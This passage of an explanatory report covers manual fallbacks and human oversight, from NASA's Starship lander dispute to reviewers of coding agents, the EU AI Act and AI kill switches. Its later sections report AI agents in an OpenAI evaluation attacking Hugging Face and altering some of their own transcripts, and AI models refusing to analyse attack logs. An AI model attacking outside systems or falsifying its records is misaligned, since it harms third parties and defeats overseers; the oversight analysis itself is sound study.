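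These jobs are much easier than diagnosing a reactor fault in ten minutes. By the third day the fuel gives off less than a tenth of the heat it produced just after shutdown, and a fresh shift can do the work with help from engineers elsewhere. But an earthquake or flood that caused the accident may also have blocked the roads, so an operator test at such a plant should include fetching and connecting the pumps.

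Passive cooling depends on assumptions about physics, much as a manual fallback depends on assumptions about people. During the 2010s, Westinghouse found that less condensed steam would return to the inner tank than it had calculated, so it changed the design to collect more. Such an error is easier to deal with than a mistaken assumption about a crew, because engineers can measure how water runs down a wall as often as they like.

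### The dispute over NASA's lunar lander

A spacecraft descending to the Moon can't wait three days for help. Whether it lands or aborts and climbs back to orbit, its engines and guidance have to keep working. Nobody on Earth could fly it well by remote control, because a radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to make the round trip.

NASA has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to build landers for Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, audited this work in *NASA’s Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* (10 March 2026). According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), the auditors found that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship spacecraft, meets NASA's requirement for manual control.

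NASA's standard requires that the crew be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude by hand. At a minimum, they must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and directly command the flight control system, which operates the engines and thrusters. An independent control system that also bypasses a failed flight control system is more robust. A screen that only lets the crew choose between landing sites proposed by the guidance computer would not qualify. The standard makes an exception for roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch from Earth, where the rocket must follow such a tight path that a pilot could only copy the computer.

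Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026), an Italian report on the audit, says that SpaceX wants to rely almost entirely on autonomous guidance. VPK.name's *Отсутствие ручного управления у Starship создаст угрозу американским астронавтам на Луне*, a Russian account, says that the audit doesn't explain the disagreement in detail. SpaceX may therefore be offering the crew some manual control that NASA considers too limited, rather than none at all.

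NASA's tracking showed the manual control risk getting worse. The auditors warned that if NASA and SpaceX didn't agree before the critical design review, when engineers largely settle a design, automation might become the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to make late and expensive changes. They thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver to protect its schedule. According to New Space Economy's summary of the audit, NASA had helped design manual controls, and the review was then due in August 2026. Blue Origin had not yet made its main decisions about manual control.

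NASA has already given SpaceX one such waiver, for the Crew Dragon capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. Astronauts can still fly Crew Dragon by hand through its touchscreens, so the waiver presumably covered only part of the requirement. SpaceX had also flown the cargo version of Dragon for years before carrying people, and SpacePolicyOnline notes that Starship won't have a comparable record on the Moon. The auditors asked NASA to study the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons, and NASA agreed.

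In May 2026, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* described the disagreement as ongoing. Since then, NASA has not committed to a lander for the first Artemis landing, planned for Artemis IV in 2028. In early November, Dinner's *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (2026) treated the choice as unsettled.

SpaceX's flights give some support to its faith in automation. *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a November flight in which a returning booster's engines stopped too soon. The guidance system detected that the booster was in the wrong position for the launch tower to catch it, and diverted it towards the Gulf of Mexico. The next day the tower caught a Starship upper stage returning from orbit, for the first time. But engineers had foreseen that a booster might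 arrive out of position and had an empty stretch of sea to send it to.

### Apollo, Starliner and Artemis II

The auditors argue from the history of Apollo, whose crews used manual control in all six Moon landings. *The Mars Tax*, a Space Review opinion piece critical of Starship, recounts this history. On the first landing, the automatic system was taking Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin towards a field of boulders, and Armstrong flew past it manually, which probably prevented an accident.

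Six landings out of six is a good record, but by the formula for a run without failures it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. It also doesn't show that automation would have failed six times, since a commander could take over because he preferred another landing spot. These takeovers were not the kind that crews find hardest, because the commanders expected to fly the last part themselves, had trained intensively for it, and were watching the ground as it approached. The computer also still helped steady the lander and control its descent. An Artemis commander who expects an automatic landing and has to take over when the system suddenly goes wrong would have a harder job.

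Modern landing sensors are also much better than Apollo's, but the landing area is more difficult. The auditors describe slopes of up to 20 degrees near the lunar south pole, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. Starship stands 171 feet tall, and NASA allows either lander to tilt no more than 8 degrees on the surface. These conditions make a bad automatic landing more likely, but they would also make it harder to land manually.

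A more recent case is Boeing's Starliner capsule. Before its first flight with astronauts, Boeing (2024) described it as fully autonomous, with manual control available if the crew needed it. Several thrusters failed as Starliner approached the space station in June 2024, and its commander, Barry Wilmore, took manual control. Tribou says in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety* that manual control helped the astronauts counter the failed thrusters. According to the Russian account, however, the audit cites Starliner as a case in which the crew was left without effective control and could have died.

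Both descriptions can be right. Wilmore could steer in place of the computer, but his commands went to the same thrusters, so he had less control as more of them failed. Ground controllers then restarted most of the failed thrusters, and the automatic system finished the docking. Starliner is good evidence that a pilot can hold a damaged spacecraft steady while others repair it. It also supports NASA's preference for a manual system that shares as little as possible with the automatic one, although any manual system still needs working thrusters.

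In April 2026 the crew of Artemis II, a flight around the Moon, tested manual control of NASA's Orion capsule. After the capsule separated from the upper stage of its rocket, the astronauts flew it near the stage, which served as a target. NASA's flight plan allowed about 70 minutes for the test.

These trials were prepared demonstrations. The commander and the pilot were both former test pilots who knew when and why they would take control, and the exercise did not depend on anything going wrong. The trials, which used a real spacecraft and real thrusters, are useful evidence about how Orion handles. They are much weaker evidence about Starship because it is a very different vehicle.

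NASA's standard mainly requires this kind of evidence about handling. Pilots rate the vehicle from 1 to 10 on the Cooper-Harper scale, where lower numbers mean it is easier to control precisely. A spacecraft must score between 1 and 3 when no failure has degraded its flight controls, though NASA may accept worse handling after a failure. NASA also requires checks in a cockpit that the displays and windows support manual flying. A lander could meet these requirements without anyone having tested it with a surprised crew.

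### Failures nobody foresaw

The best argument for keeping people in control is that designers can't automate a response to a failure they haven't imagined. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, criticise their own field for treating human variability mainly as a source of error. They argue that work never goes exactly as designers imagine, and that systems function because people adjust to the difference. They cite anaesthetists who developed an elaborate routine for setting up the screen before each operation because their new monitoring equipment didn't show blood pressure in a usable way.

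The Hudson landing supports keeping a manual fallback. The captain started the aircraft's auxiliary generator almost at once, although the checklist put that step much later, and the NTSB credited him with keeping the electrical power on. A computer that followed the checklist in order would not have started the generator so early.

Hollnagel and Dekker don't measure how often adjustments help or do harm. The cruise ship officer whose steering injured 298 people was also improvising. Their discussion of the 737 MAX also suggests that adaptability depends on knowledge. They say the pilots had little chance because nobody had told them about MCAS, so they could not adapt their skills to deal with it. By that reasoning, giving astronauts a control stick without explaining how the guidance can fail would achieve little.

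The argument about unforeseen failures is strongest for a new vehicle. Apart from any allowance for surprises, risk estimates include only the failures analysts have thought of. The audit put the acceptable chance of losing a crew during lunar operations at 1 in 40, and current estimates had Starship meeting that limit, according to New Space Economy. But NASA had underestimated the early risks of Apollo and the space shuttle.

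Making a fallback easy to test can limit its ability to deal with surprises. A button that aborts the landing is simple to explain, and crews can practise using it until they rarely get it wrong, but it helps only when aborting is the right response. Full manual control gives the crew many more ways to save themselves, but nobody can test them all, and the crew could get any of them wrong.

### When a manual control makes things worse

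An operator can override a safety system that is working. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose water. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a misleading water level made the operators think there was too much water in the system, and they cut the flow. Part of the core melted. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that it would have been relatively minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling running.

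NASA requires a human-rated system to survive at least one inadvertent operator action, even when something else has already failed. This protects a crew if someone bumps a switch. It protects them less if an operator misreads the situation and acts deliberately, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. NASA also limits manual overrides of high-level automation to cases where switching to manual control won't itself cause a catastrophe. That limit is sensible, but someone has to identify those cases beforehand.

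Manual controls add wiring, software and displays, all of which can fail. They also require training time that a late project may not have. The US Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress. According to The Space Review, it worried in 2025 that Starship's delays would leave too little time or too few facilities to train astronauts on the lander controls NASA had asked for, and that this could make a fatal landing more likely.

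A rough calculation shows when a manual fallback is worth having:

net benefit = P(automation fails) × P(takeover succeeds) − P(harmful override) − P(failure caused by the extra equipment)

Here "automation fails" means it fails in a way a person could still correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens in one landing in 100 and that crews succeed in 60% of takeovers. In every 1,000 landings, suppose two crews die because they wrongly override working automation, and one more is lost because of the extra equipment. The fallback then saves six crews per 1,000 landings and loses three, so it is worth keeping. If the automation improves until it fails only once in 1,000 landings, the fallback saves fewer than one crew and still loses three. Even if every takeover succeeded, it would save only one crew, so it would no longer be worth keeping.

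With these numbers, the fallback stops being worthwhile once the automation fails in fewer than one landing in 200. Showing a failure rate that low from flights alone, with 95% confidence, would take 598 successful landings in a row. SpaceX has to make one uncrewed landing on the Moon before it carries astronauts there. SpacePolicyOnline notes that the vehicle for that flight can leave out the life support, airlocks and elevator, so its weight will differ from the crewed lander's. Simulations and flights elsewhere add evidence, but nobody will know the failure rate of Starship's automatic landing with much confidence when the first crew uses it.

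NASA therefore seems right to insist on manual control for the first landings, and a waiver now would be harder to defend than the one for Crew Dragon. The case for a waiver would improve if Starship had a long record of landing on the Moon automatically.

NASA also shouldn't count manual control as a safety improvement until it has tested the crew. Its standard already applies a similar rule to emergency equipment. Designers can't use a fire extinguisher to show that a spacecraft tolerates failures, because the fire may be too big for it. NASA should treat an untested takeover the same way. Before including a 60% chance of rescue in its risk estimate, it should have Artemis crews attempt simulated landings in which the guidance fails without warning, at different heights and in more than one way. Those tests would probably also show that below a certain height no crew has time to take over.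 Below that height, the automation has to be safe enough by itself.

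## People who supervise AI decisions

An astronaut who takes over a landing has to fly the spacecraft. People who supervise AI systems usually have a physically easier job. They review the system's output and decide whether to accept it. A radiologist checks a scan on which software has marked a suspected bleed. A programmer approves or refuses a command from a coding agent, an AI program that can write software, run commands and change files. Many organisations depend on such checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

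### From an output to a decision

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system's outputs, assesses the risk, decides whether to intervene, and does so if necessary. For example, a radiologist compares the region marked by an AI tool with her own reading of the scan and considers how a mistake would affect the patient. She then accepts the tool's report, corrects it, or asks the hospital to stop using the tool.

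The chance of stopping a bad output breaks down in much the same way as the chance of a successful takeover:

P(error stopped) = P(overseer reviews it in time)
× P(overseer recognises the error, given the review)
× P(overseer acts correctly, given both)

The last factor is often close to 1, because refusing a command takes one click and usually leaves everything as it was. Most of the difficulty is in recognising the error, which a test of the "reject" button doesn't measure.

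A wrong AI output can look just like a right one and set off no alarm, whereas a helmsman can tell when a ship stops responding to the wheel. The AI may also be more expert than the overseer, who must then rely on indirect evidence, such as whether code passes its tests. Or it may be faster. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to guide the design of displays, so they are better evidence of how the work feels than of how many errors people miss.

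Overseers can lose their expertise too, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopy. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the aid arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. A drop of that size is worrying if the same doctors are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, although the patients may have differed between the two periods.

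An overseer can also change correct decisions to wrong ones. Suppose an AI gets 10 of 1,000 decisions wrong. The overseer corrects six of those but wrongly changes 2% of the 990 good ones, or about 20. The number of wrong decisions rises from 10 to about 24, even though the overseer caught most of the AI's errors. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct, so fewer wrong changes are enough to cancel the benefit.

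### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and medicine. Under Article 14, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
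2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must also choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

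These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate or response time, or prescribe a test. An engineer can verify the stop function with an equipment test, but testing whether overseers notice anomalies requires presenting anomalies to representative overseers. Gaube and colleagues say regulators will find it hard to turn the requirements into measurable criteria, and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough.

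The second requirement is the least demanding as written, because people can know about automation bias and still suffer from it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, provides some related evidence. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. The result is a reason not to expect much from a warning in a manual, although knowing about incidents isn't the same as knowing one's own habits.

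### How many errors people catch

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of whether people would notice a dangerous command among routine ones. In the test, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and answered its requests for permission. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

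The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they went on, about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This is useful evidence about workload, but fatigue may explain only part of the drop, because testers who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at stake.

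Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, its own automated check, which blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The company has a commercial interest in that comparison, but its figures also show that a second check can add little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people too, so an engineer who multiplies the two miss rates will overestimate the protection from using both checks.

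People did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants with no professional software background supervised a simulated day in which an AI agent took 18 actions on their behalf, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions, letting through 96 of 238.

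One likely reason for the difference is how often the requests were bad. More than one in three were bad in Yan's experiment, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a whole session. Overseers, like airport screeners, probably miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. The people, tasks and wording also differed, so the rate of bad requests probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

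Asking people for approval less often did not make them more careful. Yan had another group set rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The average number of requests fell from 18 to 10.9, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went through, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which deferred most of the decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had personally approved 133. Yan compared whole designs, so it isn't clear which feature made these participants more permissive.

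The errors in these two experiments were visible in the request itself, but many errors in finished work are not. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines defects that cause no obvious failure. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but left out the check that would have revealed a silent defect. They also sometimes misread their results. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. An organisation therefore can't find its weak points by asking overseers how sure they are or by counting the checks they run.

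Better displays may help people work faster without helping them find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they read the agent's step-by-step record. The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. They also felt more confident, which gives an overseer less reason to check again.

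The effect of time pressure is less clear, since neither Anthropic nor Yan compared hurried overseers with unhurried ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that time pressure is one of the factors that determine how closely people check an agent. This shows that people recognise the problem, but it can't be used to estimate how many more errors they miss when hurried.

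### Approving without checking

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. The figure doesn't show how many requests they read. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99%. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, and interprets the difference as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex. That is plausible, especially given the experiment with planted commands, but users may also reject plans more often because a plan contains more to disagree with.

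Survey evidence is more relevant to the question. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a time-saving tool.

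Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the code is a poor substitute for reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished program. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types without close review more often than other developers did. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people probably understate their carelessness.

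Experienced users may supervise AI agents differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. Anthropic explains both changes as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

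This could be a sensible change, since someone who has stopped reading the requests gains little from being asked. But the interruption rate is weak evidence that it works. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users may interrupt nearly twice as often without catching any more dangerous actions. Watching works best when actions are slow or reversible, because a command that deletes a database may finish before the user has read it, when it is too late to interrupt.

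In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The software now checks most actions itself, and manual approval is a fallback. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then has to judge requests after the automated check has repeatedly found problems, perhaps after hours of approving nothing. The unusual request might make the user more alert, but they may also have lost track of what the agent was doing. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger, because its testers had been answering requests throughout. A representative operator test would start with a long automatic session and then return control to the user without warning.

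### When every car asks at once

In the cases so far, the overseer could at least look at each request. During a power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025, requests arrived faster than people could answer them. The outage affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

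A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the car sometimes asks for confirmation that its choice is safe. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the power cut caused a surge in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

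Each of these requests may have been easy to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can deal with 20 requests a minute. If ten arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 40 arrive, then

cars waiting after t minutes = (40 − 20) × t

After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 30 minutes, although nobody on the team has made a mistake or slowed down. A tester who sent the team one request at a time would have measured 30 seconds for each and passed the team.

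Waits can become long even before a team reaches its limit. If requests arrive at random and one person answers them all, a standard result for simple queues is

average wait = average answering time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the fraction of time the person is busy. With an average answering time of 30 seconds, the average wait is 30 seconds when the person is busy half the time, four and a half minutes at 90%, and nine and a half minutes at 95%. A larger team that shares one queue does better, but its waits also rise steeply as it approaches full capacity. The required time for a takeover therefore has to include the time spent waiting for a person to become free.

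Ordinary service doesn't reveal the problem either. On a normal day, cars run into difficulty for mostly unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out. During a power cut, hundreds of cars have the same reason to send a request at the same moment. Waymo said that its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment, was deliberately cautious, and had worked in smaller power cuts. But the team still had spare capacity during those smaller cuts.

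Waymo's main technical remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars should then send fewer requests for confirmation, which should shorten queues, but they have to decide correctly without it. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, the size of the team or the waiting times, so outsiders can't work out how much worse an event would have to be to cause another backlog. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake. A fair test would have most of the fleet request help at once, with a normal shift on duty and a damaged phone network.

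A programmer who runs several coding agents has a small version of the same problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. An AI system's accuracy doesn't show how much work its overseers will have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An organisation that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up with about a third more work to review.

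### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on how public bodies use algorithms, for instance to assess defendants or benefit claims. Some forbade fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and often make decisions worse when they overrule it.

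His second argument is that the promise of a human check makes a doubtful algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency adopts it. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its overseers can do their job. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could go ahead.

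An overseer who catches a third of the errors is better than none only if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials working alone make 80 wrong decisions a year. An algorithm makes 120, and overseers correct 40 of them without adding any of their own. That leaves 80, so the public is no better off than before. If the overseers correct only 20, the public is worse off, and an oversight rule that made the purchase possible is partly to blame. Green's argument is therefore strongest where oversight leads an agency to buy a system it would otherwise have rejected, and much weaker where the AI would be in use regardless, as coding agents probably would be.

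Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism, and agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. In response, they specify what makes oversight effective, using a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having an overseer is not enough. The minimum standard is that people can take over when the AI fails. A higher standard is that they detect its errors, and the highest is that people and AI together do better than either would alone. The invented overseer who corrected six errors and introduced 20 would partly meet the second standard and fail the third.

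The framework also separates the conditions for effective oversight, which helps to locate the cause when oversight fails. The overseer must have the right information, notice the relevant part and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that will still work in the circumstances. Waymo's staff may have been able to interpret each request, but they couldn't answer them all in time. Someone reviewing code with a silent defect has plenty of time and authority but lacks evidence of the defect.

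Gaube and colleagues add two layers of oversight beyond the person who reviews each output. In the second layer, developers study results over weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. In the third, compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. This answers part of Green's objection, because some errors are invisible in a single case. A recruiter may find each rejection of a job applicant reasonable, while an analyst who compares thousands of them sees that the system rejects one group unfairly often. But neither added layer can undo irreversible harm.

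Gaube and colleagues wrote a template for applying the framework, in which an organisation records who monitors what, how often, and what they may do about it. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which is also a risk under the EU's two-person rule for identifying people. These trials show that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but not that an organisation that has filled it in will suffer less harm. A neatly completed template could also reassure a buyer in the way Green fears.

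It is hard to measure directly how much oversight reduces harm when serious harm is rare, and few organisations would switch off oversight to find out. They can instead give overseers past cases with known answers, at the normal pace and with about the normal share of errors. They can also plant test items in live work where someone can withdraw them safely. Organisations should count both the bad outputs that overseers stop and the good ones they spoil, and give more weight to errors that could do serious damage. Gaube and colleagues leave open what to do if the results are poor and no redesign helps. Green's answer is that the agency should then not use the system for that purpose, which seems right for decisions about a person's liberty or income.

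## Emergency shutdown of AI systems

An overseer who rejects a bad output leaves the rest of the AI system running. Sometimes people need to stop the whole system, for instance because an AI agent is attacking other companies' computers. A control that does this is known as a "kill switch". It is an emergency stop, like the stop function that the EU's AI Act requires, but it may have to stop a system running in many places at once. The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as saying the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to".

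*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes switches at several levels, from the chips that run a model to the networks that let it act online. Each switch can be narrow or broad. A network engineer can block one internet address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The people who control the switch may not work for the company that made the model.

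### What has to happen around the switch

A shutdown takes six steps:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone traces it to a particular AI system and finds out where that system is running.
3. The staff choose a measure that would stop it.
4. They obtain the authority to use that measure.
5. They carry it out.
6. They confirm that the activity has stopped.

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest answering four questions before ordering a shutdown: where the incident originates, which measure or combination of measures would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. These questions cover most of the steps in a shutdown, but they apply only once somebody has noticed an AI incident. They also leave out whether the person ordering the shutdown has the authority to make whoever controls the measure cut off paying customers.

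The choice of measure depends on the results of the tracing. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider can block the account. If an agent has left a contained environment without its operator's knowledge, several organisations may have to take broader measures together.

Operators can easily overlook confirming that a shutdown worked, because using the switch seems to complete it. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, so stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. The article also cites August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns that ending an agent's processes may not be enough and that staff may have to cut its network access and its link to the model.

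### Thirty seconds out of 95 minutes

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent at a software company starts copying customer records to an outside server at 3:00 on a Saturday morning. The company has a switch that stops an agent in 30 seconds, and engineers have tested it many times.

| Step | What happens | Time taken | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An analyst opens an alert about unusual traffic | 20 min | 3:20 |
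| Trace | The night shift rules out a human intruder and finds the agent | 35 min | 3:55 |
| Choose | They decide to stop this agent and leave the others running | 10 min | 4:05 |
| Obtain authority | They wake a manager and explain | 15 min | 4:20 |
| Carry out | They use the switch | 30 s | 4:20:30 |
| Confirm | They check network records for further copying | 14 min 30 s | 4:35 |

The switch accounts for about 0.5% of the 95 minutes, so a faster one would make almost no difference. If the agent would finish copying the sensitive records at 4:00, the available time is 60 minutes. The required time is 80.5 minutes, because the copying ends when the switch works, so the time margin is minus 20.5 minutes. If the night shift could act without waking a manager, the required time would fall to 65.5 minutes, which is still too long. If they also traced the agent in half the time, the required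 time would fall to 48 minutes, and they would save some of the records.

The last step matters most when the first attempt fails. If the network records show at 4:35 that a second process is still copying, the staff have to choose a new measure, get it approved and carry it out. At the same speed, that takes another 25.5 minutes.

### The response to the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was evaluating the hacking ability of its AI agents when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI dated the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July in a technical report published in August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied the agents' records separately. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also dates the start of the attack to Saturday 11 July,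 and reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the company had detected and contained the intrusion and told the police, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

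On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity on its own systems. The next day its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was when OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same. OpenAI told Hugging Face, began containment that day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

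OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until nine days after it began, when it had been over for a week. A perfect shutdown switch would not have helped, because nobody at OpenAI knew its agents were causing harm. Hugging Face knew about the harm but not its source. A shutdown plan needs a quick way for victims to reach someone who can compare their evidence with the developer's records.

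OpenAI had come closer to stopping its agents in an earlier episode. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation. The response stalled when the staff on call advised that stopping the run was not required. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found a serious compromise, took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face arose from the new runs.

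OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The staff on call faced a hard judgement, since an evaluation of hacking ability is bound to set off alerts about hacking. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack. But the decision suggests that staff need to agree beforehand on what an evaluation may do and what should make them stop it.

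Investigators also had trouble with the evidence. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and METR's team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Some records were false because agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the first two AI models Hugging Face tried refused to analyse its logs, which contained real attack commands, and it had to switch to a Chinese model.

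A response can be much faster when one organisation has all the information. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during its own cyber evaluation. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. The institute was running the agents, could see the transfers and needed nobody else's permission. The hour began when staff detected the transfers, so it excludes the time they took to notice them.

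### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

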